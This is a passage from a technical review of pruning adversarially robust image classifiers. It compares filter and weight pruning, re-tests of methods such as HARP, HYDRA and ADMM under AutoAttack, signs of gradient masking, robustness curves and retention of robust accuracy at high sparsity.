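A convolutional layer in the middle of a network might have 100 input channels and 100 filters of size 3 by 3. Each filter has nine weights per input channel, or 900 in total, so the layer has 90,000 weights. Each filter produces one output channel. If each output channel has 16 by 16 values, the layer applies every filter at 256 positions and performs about 23 million multiplications per image.

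In a layer with 100 filters and 90,000 weights, removing 90 per cent of the single weights leaves 9,000, an average of 90 per filter. The layer still has all 100 filters and all 100 output channels.

Removing 90 of the filters deletes 81,000 weights and 90 output channels. In the next layer, 810 of the 900 weights in each filter then have no input and can be removed too. Ye and colleagues point out that this makes channel pruning, which some papers treat as a separate method, equivalent to filter pruning. If every layer loses 90 per cent of its filters, a middle layer keeps 10 filters with 10 input channels each. That is 900 weights, a sparsity of 99 per cent. For a sparsity of about 90 per cent, each layer should lose only 68 of its 100 filters.

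| | Weights | Multiplications | Output values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 90,000 | 23.0 million | 25,600 |
| 90% of single weights removed | 9,000 | 2.3 million | 25,600 |
| 68% of filters removed in every layer | 9,216 | 2.4 million | 8,192 |
| 90% of filters removed in every layer | 900 | 0.2 million | 2,560 |

The second row assumes hardware that skips every zero.

Column pruning falls between removing whole filters and removing single weights. If it keeps the same 90 of the 900 positions in each of 100 filters, all the output channels remain, but the weights fit into a dense 100 by 90 matrix with no zeros to skip.

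ResNets complicate filter pruning because their shortcuts add a block's input to its output, which works only if the channels match. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* therefore gives each shortcut layer the same quota as the connected input layer of its block. Weight pruning avoids the problem because it never changes a layer's size.

### Storage, arithmetic and running time

At 32 bits per weight, the dense layer in the example takes up 360,000 bytes. Removing 68 per cent of the filters reduces this to about a tenth. The 9,000 scattered weights left after removing single weights take up slightly less space, but their positions must be stored too. At one bit per position in the dense layer, this adds 11,250 bytes and brings the total to 13 per cent of the original. With 8-bit weights, the positions take up more space than the weights, and the total is 22.5 per cent of the dense layer's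 size at 8 bits. More compact records of the positions narrow the gap, but they always take up some space.

How much arithmetic pruning saves depends on which layers lose weights, because early layers use each weight at many more positions in the image than late layers. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the last three convolutional layers hold 48 per cent of the convolutional weights but perform 9 per cent of the multiplications. HARP keeps more of the early layers, so it saves less arithmetic than removing the same fraction of weights from every layer to reach the same overall sparsity.

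The two kinds of pruning differ most in running time. According to Piras and colleagues, weight pruning gives only a limited speedup on regular hardware and needs dedicated hardware to reach its full benefit. Processors are fastest when they read neighbouring numbers in long runs, and looking up the position of each remaining weight interrupts those runs. Removing filters avoids these lookups because it leaves a smaller dense layer. The layer's running time still may not fall in proportion to its arithmetic, because moving data also takes time and a very small layer can leave much of a graphics processor idle.

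### Early comparisons under PGD

In Ye and colleagues' ADMM experiments on CIFAR-10, weight pruning gave the highest clean and robust accuracy, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Ye and colleagues attribute this order to the extra constraint that filter pruning imposes. A filter-pruned network is a weight-pruned network whose zeros form whole filters, so the best weight mask must have a training loss no higher than that of the best filter mask with the same number of weights.

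The size of the gap is less certain. Piras and colleagues list Ye and colleagues' results at 93.75 per cent sparsity. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD was 47.0 per cent after weight pruning and 39.0 per cent after filter pruning, and on VGG-16 it was 45.0 and 35.0 per cent. At that sparsity a sixteenth remains, but keeping a sixteenth of the filters leaves only about one weight in 256. Ye and colleagues don't make clear whether their weight-pruned networks kept the same number of weights as the filter-pruned ones or a sixteenth of all weights. The second is more likely, because ADMM reached only 42.3 per cent under PGD on ResNet-18 when Zhao and Wressnegger removed 99 per cent of the single weights. If so, the weight-pruned networks had about 16 times as many weights as the filter-pruned ones, and the comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by removing filters instead of single weights.

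When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from 51 per cent to 38.0 per cent with HYDRA and 34.7 per cent with magnitude pruning. Clean accuracy was also 1.1 points higher with HYDRA than with magnitude pruning. Removing half the filters leaves about a quarter of the weights in most layers, yet HYDRA's robust accuracy was higher, at 41.7 per cent, when it removed single weights and kept only 1 per cent of them.

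Much of that damage probably comes from removing the same share of filters from every layer. HYDRA gained more than 7 points at the same level of channel pruning when it used the unequal shares that Heracles found. Freezing the weights may also contribute, because the remaining filters cannot adjust to the removal of others while HYDRA searches for a mask, as they can with ADMM.

### Filters and weights under AutoAttack

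Piras and colleagues tested four methods, pruning both whole filters and single weights. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a bound of 8/255. It has no ADMM results for filter pruning on SVHN, where Piras and colleagues had trouble training the method.

| Network and data | Method | Weights, 90% | Filters, 50% | Filters, 75% | Filters, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
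| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ADMM | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.7 | 78.8 / 40.8 | 70.5 / 37.3 |
| | HARP | 83.4 / 45.4 | 77.4 / 42.7 | 80.1 / 42.1 | 77.9 / 41.6 |
| | PwoA | 83.3 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 44.8 | 81.8 / 37.9 | 76.4 / 28.6 |
| | TwinRep | 76.4 / 42.9 | 79.9 / 45.6 | 79.4 / 45.2 | 78.4 / 44.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ADMM | 74.8 / 39.9 | 74.6 / 39.7 | 70.5 / 37.7 | 58.6 / 31.8 |
| | HARP | 80.7 / 42.8 | 76.7 / 40.0 | 73.6 / 39.1 | 66.5 / 35.6 |
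| | PwoA | 67.5 / 30.5 | 66.3 / 30.2 | 63.4 / 24.9 | 57.7 / 18.4 |
| | TwinRep | 75.4 / 41.8 | 77.7 / 43.1 | 77.6 / 42.8 | 76.3 / 42.1 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | HARP | 93.0 / 45.4 | 91.7 / 45.8 | 92.1 / 46.8 | 91.0 / 45.3 |
| | PwoA | 92.4 / 42.7 | 92.6 / 41.7 | 92.6 / 38.7 | 91.4 / 31.7 |
| | TwinRep | 88.9 / 46.7 | 90.7 / 37.3 | 88.7 / 45.3 | 85.4 / 45.1 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | HARP | 92.7 / 44.0 | 91.5 / 44.1 | 89.1 / 42.5 | 87.9 / 39.3 |
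| | PwoA | 89.3 / 39.0 | 89.2 / 39.1 | 89.2 / 33.9 | 87.2 / 24.6 |
| | TwinRep | 87.2 / 45.5 | 89.9 / 45.8 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 89.6 / 44.8 |

At a nominal 90 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is lower with filter pruning than with weight pruning, by 6.4 to 8.1 points for ADMM, 3.8 to 7.2 for HARP and 12.1 to 16.8 for PwoA. PwoA relies on imitating the dense network, so it probably loses the most accuracy when pruning makes the two networks very different. On ResNet-18, its accuracy is still close to the weight-pruned result with half the filters removed, but falls quickly as more are removed.

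For HARP's ResNet-18 on SVHN, it makes almost no difference whether whole filters or single weights are removed. TwinRep does slightly better when it removes single weights on SVHN and whole filters on CIFAR-10, but small differences on SVHN mean little. TwinRep's ResNet-18 reaches 37.3 per cent there with half its filters removed, about 8 points less than with 75 or 90 per cent removed, which suggests that one training run went badly.

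### Are the two kinds of network the same size?

Piras and colleagues define sparsity as the share of "parameters" removed, where a parameter can be a single weight or a whole filter. Taken literally, this definition means that a filter-pruned network at 90 per cent sparsity has lost 90 per cent of its filters, and therefore about 99 per cent of its weights. A weight-pruned network of equal size would then be at 99 per cent sparsity. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10, again by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

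| Method | ResNet-18, weights 99% | ResNet-18, filters 90% | VGG-16, weights 99% | VGG-16, filters 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 37.2 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| HARP | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 35.6 |
| PwoA | 29.0 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| TwinRep | 36.1 | 44.3 | 38.5 | 42.1 |

On this reading, ADMM does as well with filters as with single weights, PwoA does about as well or better with filters, and only HARP clearly does better with single weights. The near-identical ADMM figures may be a coincidence, and the four implementations may not all measure sparsity the same way. HARP's filter version, for instance, targets a number of operations. To show how much robustness networks lose to filter pruning at equal size, the benchmark would need to report how many weights remain in each network.

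### Why TwinRep does better with filters

TwinRep has the highest robust accuracy of the four methods at every level of filter pruning on CIFAR-10. On both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, its filter-pruned network at 90 per cent sparsity is more robust than seven of the benchmark's ten weight-pruned networks at the same sparsity. Piras and colleagues suggest that TwinRep benefits from being able to prune some layers more than others. This could explain its lead over ADMM, but not why its filter version beats its weight version, since both versions can do this.

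A more likely reason is that the weight version did unusually badly in the benchmark. On ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was about 2 points below TwinRep's published figure at 90 per cent sparsity and 11 points below it at 99 per cent, where it reached 65.0 per cent. Because clean accuracy is measured without an attack, these gaps must come from differences in training or pruning rather than from a stronger attack.

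The robust accuracies show the same pattern. With half its filters removed, ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from a published 48.6 per cent under PGD to 45.6 per cent under AutoAttack in the benchmark, a drop of 3.0 points. With 90 per cent of its weights removed, it fell more than twice as far, from 49.3 to 42.9 per cent. In the published results, the weight-pruned network was more robust than the filter-pruned one, even though it was sparser.

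It is also unclear whether the benchmark trained the two versions alike. Its taxonomy lists only adversarial training with PGD for TwinRep, without separate settings for filters and weights. The versions also factorise the layers differently, and the filter version's square matrices may make training easier. A comparison that isolates the effect of removing filters would need to give both versions the same representation, training schedule and final number of weights.

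### When filter pruning is the better choice

A weight-pruned network runs at nearly the same speed as the dense one on a phone or graphics processor that gains little from scattered zeros. The alternatives for a faster network are removing whole filters and training a small dense network from scratch. In the ADMM experiments, removing filters gave better results than training from scratch at every width.

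Filter pruning also shrinks the feature maps that the processor must hold in memory, which weight pruning leaves unchanged. The size of the feature maps can matter more than the size of the weights, because the early layers of an image classifier have few weights but large feature maps.

If speed is the goal, the number of weights is a poor target. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore replace it in HARP's penalty when they remove channels:

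$$\max\Big\{\frac{\mathrm{FLOPs}(\theta \odot m)}{a_t\,\mathrm{FLOPs}(\theta)} - 1,\; 0\Big\} .$$

FLOPs are the arithmetic operations needed for one image, and $a_t$ is the share of them that may remain. Each input channel has one importance score, initially proportional to the sum of the channel's absolute weights. This penalty, like the one in in-train pruning, is strongest for the layers that perform the most arithmetic.

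On CIFAR-10, with networks pruned to the same number of operations, HARP and ADMM performed about equally well down to a quarter of the original count, and HARP was better at a tenth and a twentieth. Channel pruning with HYDRA did serious harm even at half the operations, consistent with the large drop that Sehwag and colleagues had found. These comparisons use 10-step PGD. They count operations rather than measure running time, so they don't show which network would be fastest on a particular device. A table of measured times for layers of different widths could replace the operation count in the penalty.

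ANP-VS also removes filters, but Zhao and Wressnegger left it out of this comparison because its published code weakens the attack. The code rescales images so that pixel values can fall outside the range 0 to 1, then clips the attacked images to that range. When they trained ANP-VS with correctly scaled images, its robust accuracy was 31.1 per cent instead of 57.3.

Weight pruning is the better choice when storage or download size is the main limit, or when the device has hardware that can take advantage of scattered zeros. Piras and colleagues note that support for this kind of sparsity is growing. They also consider weight pruning useful for testing because it is easier to implement.

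### Fixed patterns of zeros

Hardware can use scattered zeros more easily when they follow a fixed pattern. The best-known pattern keeps at most two weights in every group of four. Nvidia's graphics processors have supported it since 2020 and can in principle multiply matrices pruned this way twice as fast. Recording each kept weight's position in its group takes two bits, so the storage for four 16-bit weights falls from 64 bits to 36.

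Most methods could adopt the pattern easily. ADMM's projection would keep the two entries with the largest absolute values in each group, and HYDRA would keep the two with the highest-ranked scores. However, the pattern limits which weights can be removed. If an unrestricted mask kept half the weights in random places, only 37.5 per cent of the groups would contain exactly two kept weights, and about 19 per cent of all mask entries would have to change to fit the pattern.

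This pattern should do little harm to robustness at 50 per cent sparsity, since magnitude pruning removed about half the weights of a robust VGG-16 with little loss, even without fine-tuning. However, that pruning could remove weights anywhere in a layer, without following a pattern. The benchmark covers only the removal of single weights and whole filters, so it gives no robust accuracy for this pattern. The pattern also cannot exceed 50 per cent sparsity, and robustness-aware methods gain most over magnitude pruning at 90 to 99 per cent.

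### Hardware faults in pruned robust networks

Specialised chips that store weights in physical memory cells can have faults that fix a weight at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such faults in a small network for MNIST with three convolutional layers. They removed the smallest 20 to 80 per cent of its weights, retrained it, and then set growing shares of the remaining weights to zero. Without faults, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD stayed between 89.6 and 92.3 per cent at every sparsity. With 40 per cent of the remaining weights faulty, robust accuracy was 60.5 per cent for the unpruned network, 81.1 at 40 per cent sparsity and 54.8 at 80 per cent. With 80 per cent faulty, every network was close to random guessing. They conclude that pruning does not make a robust network noticeably more sensitive to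 faults, but that adversarial training does, because clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than after ordinary training. The evidence on pruning is weak, because the five runs of the unpruned network at 40 per cent faults had a standard deviation of almost 30 points. A weight stuck at zero is equivalent to one removed at random without fine-tuning, so the large spread mainly shows how much accuracy depends on which weights are lost. The study did not test filter-pruned networks or real chips.

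## Re-testing pruned networks under stronger attacks

Most published accuracies for pruned robust networks come from the people who proposed the method, who also chose the attack, training schedule and sparsity. Piras and colleagues tested methods under common conditions for a survey first posted in September 2024. They read more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and found 26 that propose a new way to make a network both small and robust. Only 11 of these methods had a usable implementation. The researchers used them to produce 168 pruned networks, then attacked the networks on the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

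Using the full test set matters, even though AutoAttack is slow, because a smaller sample gives a larger margin of error. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 45 per cent, the choice of images alone gives a margin of about 1 point either way. With 1,024 images, the number used in the privacy study *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the margin is about 3 points, which is larger than many of the differences between pruning methods.

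### When and how a method prunes

The survey classifies each method first by when it fixes the mask. Fifteen of the 26 fix it after training, in the familiar three steps, and five fix it during training. The other six prune "before training", a slightly confusing name because most of them first train a dense network for a while, solely to find a mask. They then reset the surviving weights, usually to their original random values, and train the sparse network from there. Piras and colleagues treat the first run as a search for an architecture and the second as the real training.

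The other half of the classification covers how a method prunes. It records whether the method removes single weights, whole structures or both, and the criterion for choosing them. It also records whether pruning is local, with the same share removed from every layer, or global, with shares that can differ. For methods that prune after training, it also records whether they reach the target in one cut or several, for example by removing 30 per cent of the original weights three times. Studies that tried both found little difference, and most recent methods use one cut because it takes less computation.

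| Mask fixed | Methods | Examples | Local pruning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 15 | ADMM, HYDRA, HARP, PwoA, MAD | 8 |
| Before training | 6 | RST, RobustBird | 1 |
| During training | 5 | TwinRep, FlyingBird, DNR | 0 |

The last column shows a problem with comparing methods that prune during training with those that prune afterwards. More than half of the methods that prune afterwards remove the same share from every layer, while none of those that prune during training is restricted to that. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing equal and unequal layer-wise sparsity, which makes a large difference at 99 per cent sparsity.

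The pruning criteria vary less than the methods' names suggest. Eleven methods use various importance scores. Thirteen rank weights by magnitude, seven of them directly and six after a solver or a penalty has changed the weights. The remaining two are connectivity sampling and RFP, which removes filters with large gradients.

### What the original papers had tested

Piras and colleagues also checked how each of the 26 papers had measured robustness. Only nine had used AutoAttack. Three had not run even 10 steps of PGD, the survey's minimum. None had plotted a full robustness curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the permitted change to the image grows.

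Some of these gaps are excusable because several of the papers came out before AutoAttack. The re-test cannot fill all of them. Seventeen papers did not use AutoAttack and only 11 methods had usable code, so at least six methods have not been tested with AutoAttack in either their original papers or the re-test. The true number is probably higher, because HARP, MAD and others were tested with it in both.

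In 2026, Dangarikar and Merkel tested their pruned MNIST networks with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step. On the networks without hardware faults, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher under FGSM than under 40-step PGD at every level of pruning. Reporting only the FGSM results would have overstated the robustness of all these networks.

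### How a weak attack inflates the score

Let $C$ be a network's clean accuracy and $R$ its true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the bound. The difference $C - R$ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that a perfect attacker could break. If a real attack succeeds on a fraction $q$ of those, the measured robust accuracy is

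$$\widehat R = R + (1-q)(C-R) .$$

Suppose a network has 80 per cent clean accuracy and 42 per cent true robust accuracy, so that 38 per cent of the images are classified correctly but vulnerable to attack. Its measured robust accuracy is 45.8 per cent under an attack that breaks nine in ten of the vulnerable images, and 49.6 per cent under one that breaks eight in ten.

Weak attacks distort comparisons between networks with similar clean accuracy mainly because $q$ varies between networks. A second network might have 80 per cent clean accuracy and 45 per cent true robust accuracy. If the attack breaks 95 per cent of its vulnerable images, its measured robust accuracy is 46.8 per cent, and the less robust first network appears almost 3 points better. Something similar happened with HARP and HYDRA on SVHN, where switching from PGD to AutoAttack reversed their order.

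Published figures allow a rough estimate of $q$. On Sehwag and colleagues' dense VGG-16, 50-step PGD missed about a tenth of the images that AutoAttack broke, and AutoAttack presumably missed some vulnerable images too.

### What gradient masking looks like

The worst case is gradient masking, where the network has many adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead the attack to them. This failure also occurs with very confident networks and with coarse rounding.

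Several symptoms give it away:

- An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many. Normally the extra steps can only help the attacker.
- A method that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, breaks images that survived PGD.
- Adversarial examples made on a different network work better than those made on the network itself.
- Accuracy stays high when the bound becomes absurdly large. With a bound of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. Any accuracy above that of guessing the most common class then means that the attack has failed.

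The third symptom is hard to test. Pintor (2022), in *Towards Debugging and Improving Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, recommends transferred examples as a check but warns that many factors affect whether they transfer. If they fail to fool the network, it may be robust, or the examples may have been poor.

None of these signs is conclusive on its own either. In the experiments of Dangarikar and Merkel, the unpruned network with 40 per cent of its weights faulty had 59.2 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 60.5 under PGD, so the one-step attack did slightly more damage. But results varied so much between runs that this 1.3-point reversal means nothing. The HYDRA network for SVHN in the TwinRep comparison is more suspicious. Its accuracy halved between a single-step attack and 50-step PGD, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 13 points. Because each stronger attack reduced accuracy so much,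 even the AutoAttack figure may overstate the network's robustness.

### Published figures and re-tested ones

The PGD accuracies in the original papers are mostly about 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the AutoAttack accuracies in the benchmark. TwinRep has the widest of these gaps. Its CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 90 per cent sparsity has an accuracy of 49.3 per cent under PGD and 42.9 per cent under AutoAttack.

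It would be a mistake to read the whole 6.4 points as the effect of a better attack. Piras and colleagues had to produce the networks again, so the two figures belong to different networks, and in some comparisons to different sparsities too. Write $P$ for accuracy under PGD and $A$ for accuracy under AutoAttack. Let $s$ be the published sparsity and $s'$ the re-tested one. The gap is then a sum of three differences:

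$$P_s^{\text{old}} - A_{s'}^{\text{new}} = \underbrace{P_s^{\text{old}} - A_s^{\text{old}}}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{A_s^{\text{old}} - A_s^{\text{new}}}_{\text{retraining}} + \underbrace{A_s^{\text{new}} - A_{s'}^{\text{new}}}_{\text{sparsity}} .$$

Only the first is evidence of how far PGD overestimates robustness. Measuring that requires running both attacks on the same network, and two of the original papers come close enough to doing so. The HARP figures in the table come from separate experiments, but their clean accuracies agree to within 0.3 points, so the networks are the same or nearly the same.

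| CIFAR-10 network | Sparsity | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA's VGG-16 | dense | 51.9 | 48.3 | 3.6 |
| | 95% | 48.7 | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| HARP's ResNet-18 | 99% | 50.4 | 45.6 | 4.8 |
| | 99.9% | 39.4 | 34.3 | 5.1 |
| HARP's VGG-16 | 99% | 48.7 | 42.5 | 6.2 |
| | 99.9% | 37.4 | 32.2 | 5.2 |

HYDRA's PGD attack used 50 steps and 10 restarts, while HARP's used only 10 steps, which may be why HARP's differences are larger. The training also differed, so the table doesn't prove this explanation. It suggests that the choice of attack alone changes measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 4 to 6 points. It gives no sign that PGD overestimates the robustness of pruned networks much more than that of dense ones.

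Retraining HARP hardly changed its results. At 99 per cent sparsity, the benchmark's AutoAttack figures for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are within half a point of those in Zhao and Wressnegger's original paper, which also used AutoAttack.

TwinRep differs in that its clean accuracy was also lower in the re-test. On ResNet-18 at 99 per cent sparsity, its robust accuracy fell by 11.0 points, from 47.1 under PGD to 36.1 under AutoAttack. The change of attack accounts for at most 6.2 points anywhere in the table, so a good part of this drop probably comes from retraining. Retraining lowered MAD's robust accuracy by about 5 points under the same attack.

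Retraining can also raise a score. In their later work on S2AP, Piras and colleagues retrained HARP, this time with the TRADES loss, and tested it with the same AutoAttack and bound. ResNet-18 scored 4.1 points higher than in the benchmark at 90 per cent sparsity and 3.3 points lower at 99 per cent. VGG-16 scored 2.7 points higher at 90 per cent and 0.6 points lower at 99 per cent. The change of loss may explain much of this, so these aren't pure repeats. Still, when a method's score moves by 3 or 4 points between two careful evaluations, a 1-point lead doesn't show that it is better than a rival.

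The published ADMM results are for networks at 93.75 per cent sparsity, while the benchmark's networks are at 90 per cent. The benchmark's networks have more weights and ought to be more robust, but they score 3.3 points lower on ResNet-18 and 5.1 points lower on VGG-16. These gaps would probably be wider at equal sparsity.

### Robustness curves

AutoAttack answers one question per run, which is how many images survive at a fixed bound. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network fail:

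$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\min_{\delta}\, \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k g_k(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The benchmark uses HO-FMN, a version of the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN sets a bound on how much it can alter each image. After each attempt, it tightens the bound if the altered image fools the network and loosens it otherwise. HO-FMN first searches for the attack settings that work best on each network, since the default settings may work well on one network and fail on another.

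Once every image has its smallest successful change, a single run gives robust accuracy at every bound, because

$$R(\epsilon) = \text{share of images with } \|\delta^*(x)\|_\infty > \epsilon ,$$

where images that the network already gets wrong have a distance of zero. The same curve from AutoAttack would take a separate run for each point.

Suppose two networks are attacked on the same five images. For the first network, the smallest successful changes to the images are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, in units of 1/255. For the second, they are 0, 3, 9, 13 and 14.

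| Bound | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Second network | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Someone who tests only at 8/255 would choose the second network. Against an attacker limited to half that change, the first is far better.

The real curves also cross, though much less dramatically. In the benchmark, HARP is the most robust at small perturbations, FlyingBird near the usual 8/255, and HYDRA at large ones. HARP leads at small perturbations because every curve starts at the network's clean accuracy, and HARP's is high. HYDRA's lead at large ones may have little to do with its mask. The taxonomy lists a different adversarial training objective for HYDRA than for FlyingBird, and the training loss affects how a network trades clean accuracy for robustness to larger perturbations. Testing this would require pruning with all three methods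 under the same loss.

Like any measurement that relies on an attack, the curve can overstate robustness. If the attack misses the smallest change that fools the network and finds a larger one, the image looks more robust than it is, and the curve lies too high.

### A method that did not reproduce

RST, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an extreme case of pruning before training because it never trains the weights. It starts from a network with random weights and uses a robust loss to learn which ones to keep. Piras and colleagues ran it in the benchmark but could not reproduce its published robustness.

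The original results could still be correct, because RST is unusually sensitive to small differences in set-up. Its performance depends entirely on the initial weights and the mask search. HYDRA and HARP can make up for a mediocre mask with a hundred passes of fine-tuning, but RST has no fine-tuning step. Piras and colleagues left RST out of their ImageNet tests of S2AP because, without fine-tuning, its accuracy was too low after a moderate number of training passes.

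The simplest way to settle such a case is to test the original saved weights, which removes retraining from the comparison. The benchmark is public and accepts new entries, so anyone who still has the RST checkpoints could submit them for testing. For the 15 methods without usable code, testing saved weights may be the only way to check the published figures.

### What to ask of a new claim

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) prunes an image classifier to help it cope with new kinds of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs. As a side result, it describes the networks at 80 per cent sparsity as "substantially more robust" than dense ones, because they did better against FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. The paper suggests that the removed weights may be the ones that attacks exploit, which is possible. But pruning may also have changed how confident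 the network is, and so how well PGD's gradients work. Testing the networks with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would help distinguish between these explanations.

A claim about a pruned network's robustness is worth much more if the paper provides the following:

- **AutoAttack on the full test set, with the result of each attack.** *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. The separate results matter because Square Attack runs on the images that the gradient-based attacks failed to break. If it breaks many of them, the gradients are probably masked.
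- **At least one attack from outside the usual set.** A defence can be tuned, even unintentionally, to the attacks everyone runs. Cinà (2025), in *AttackBench*, recommends different attacks for this reason. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 goes further and asks for attacks adapted to the particular defence, together with evidence that they have converged.
- **A dense network and a magnitude-pruned one with the same training.** Both need the same loss, extra images and number of passes as the new method, or the comparison measures those instead. The magnitude baseline should use unequal layer shares, which cost almost nothing to compute.
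- **The number of weights left in each layer.** "90 per cent" can mean filters or weights, and a network average can hide a layer that is almost empty.
- **Several complete runs, from the mask search onwards.** Attacking one finished network five times shows how stable the attack is and says nothing about whether the method would produce an equally robust network again.
- **The saved weights.** With these, a reader can run next year's attack on the same network.

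## How much robust accuracy survives at high sparsity

When a pruned network has low robust accuracy, pruning may have done the damage, or the dense network may never have been very robust. Retention separates the two cases. It divides the pruned network's robust accuracy by the dense network's, under the same attack and bound:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{R_{\text{pruned}}}{R_{\text{dense}}} .$$

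If pruning lowers a network's robust accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent, its retention is 80 per cent. Even a useless network can have a retention above zero. A CIFAR-10 network that gives every image the same label is right on a tenth of the test set, and no attack can change its answers. Its robust accuracy is therefore 10 per cent, which is a retention of 20 per cent if the dense network scored 50 per cent.

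### Ten methods on CIFAR-10

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues covers ten methods that remove individual weights. The table gives their robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a bound of 8/255. Only the first five methods start from a fully trained dense network. Li20 is a lottery-ticket method from 2020 that, like RobustBird, uses a first training run only to find its mask.

| Method | ResNet-18, dense | 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG-16, dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
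|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 35.6 |
| ADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| MAD | 43.5 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 25.9 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 45.1 | 30.5 | 26.4 | 15.4 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 | – | 44.0 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
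| TwinRep | – | 42.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | – | 41.8 | 40.8 | 38.5 |
| RobustBird | – | 43.4 | 44.6 | 37.1 | – | 41.6 | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Li20 | – | 41.3 | 39.3 | 31.4 | – | 39.3 | 38.3 | 31.2 |
| RST | – | 14.3 | 16.8 | 15.2 | – | 27.0 | 23.9 | 14.8 |

On ResNet-18 at 90 per cent sparsity, the five methods with a dense starting point retain 92 to 98 per cent of its robust accuracy. At 99 per cent sparsity, HARP retains 92 per cent, ADMM 84, HYDRA 83, MAD 67 and PwoA 59. The order is similar on VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, from 93 per cent for HARP down to 34 for PwoA, but PwoA has already dropped to 68 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity.

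FlyingBird has the highest robust accuracy at 90 and 95 per cent sparsity on both networks, and HARP has the highest at 99 per cent, where only these two methods exceed 40 per cent robust accuracy. Piras and colleagues suggest that both benefit from optimising how much of each layer to prune. Varying the amount between layers is evidently not enough, since MAD and TwinRep also do that and score much lower.

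### Two ways to lose robust accuracy

A pruned network can lose robust accuracy by misclassifying more unaltered images, or by giving way to attack on more of the images it still gets right. If $C$ is clean accuracy, $R/C$ is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, and retention splits into two factors:

$$\frac{R_{\text{pruned}}}{R_{\text{dense}}} = \frac{C_{\text{pruned}}}{C_{\text{dense}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{pruned}}/C_{\text{pruned}}}{R_{\text{dense}}/C_{\text{dense}}} .$$

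The table applies this to the benchmark's scores at 99 per cent sparsity.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy kept | Correct images that survive, dense → pruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HARP | 102% | 61% → 55% | 92% |
| | HYDRA | 91% | 59% → 54% | 83% |
| | ADMM | 90% | 56% → 52% | 84% |
| | MAD | 73% | 54% → 50% | 67% |
| | PwoA | 94% | 61% → 38% | 59% |
| VGG-16 | HARP | 99% | 56% → 53% | 93% |
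| | HYDRA | 90% | 55% → 50% | 83% |
| | ADMM | 77% | 56% → 54% | 75% |
| | MAD | 57% | 53% → 60% | 64% |
| | PwoA | 73% | 56% → 26% | 34% |

MAD and PwoA retain similar shares of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 but lose the rest in different ways. MAD's pruned network misclassifies many more clean images, but those it still classifies correctly withstand attack about as well as before. On VGG-16 they withstand it better than before, probably because only the easiest images are still classified correctly. PwoA's ResNet-18 still classifies most clean images correctly but is much less resistant to attack, as one might expect from a method that uses no attacked images.

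On ResNet-18, HARP's robust accuracy is 6.7 points higher than HYDRA's, but nearly 6 of those points come from its higher clean accuracy (83.1 against 72.2 per cent). The two pruned networks resist attack almost equally well on the images they classify correctly. At this sparsity, then, most of any gain from learning how much of each layer to keep is in clean accuracy.

### Why the percentages are rough

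A method can retain a high share of its robust accuracy partly because its dense network was less robust to begin with. At 90 per cent sparsity on ResNet-18, ADMM retains 98 per cent of its dense network's robust accuracy and HARP retains 92 per cent, yet HARP's pruned network is more robust by 1.7 points. The dense ResNet-18 scores differ by up to 6 points because the training recipes differ. Piras and colleagues removed one difference by training HYDRA without its usual extra images, but they kept others.

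HARP and PwoA are the only pair that started from the same dense networks, because the benchmark used HARP's for both. On ResNet-18 they tie at 90 per cent sparsity, but at 99 per cent HARP is 16.5 points ahead.

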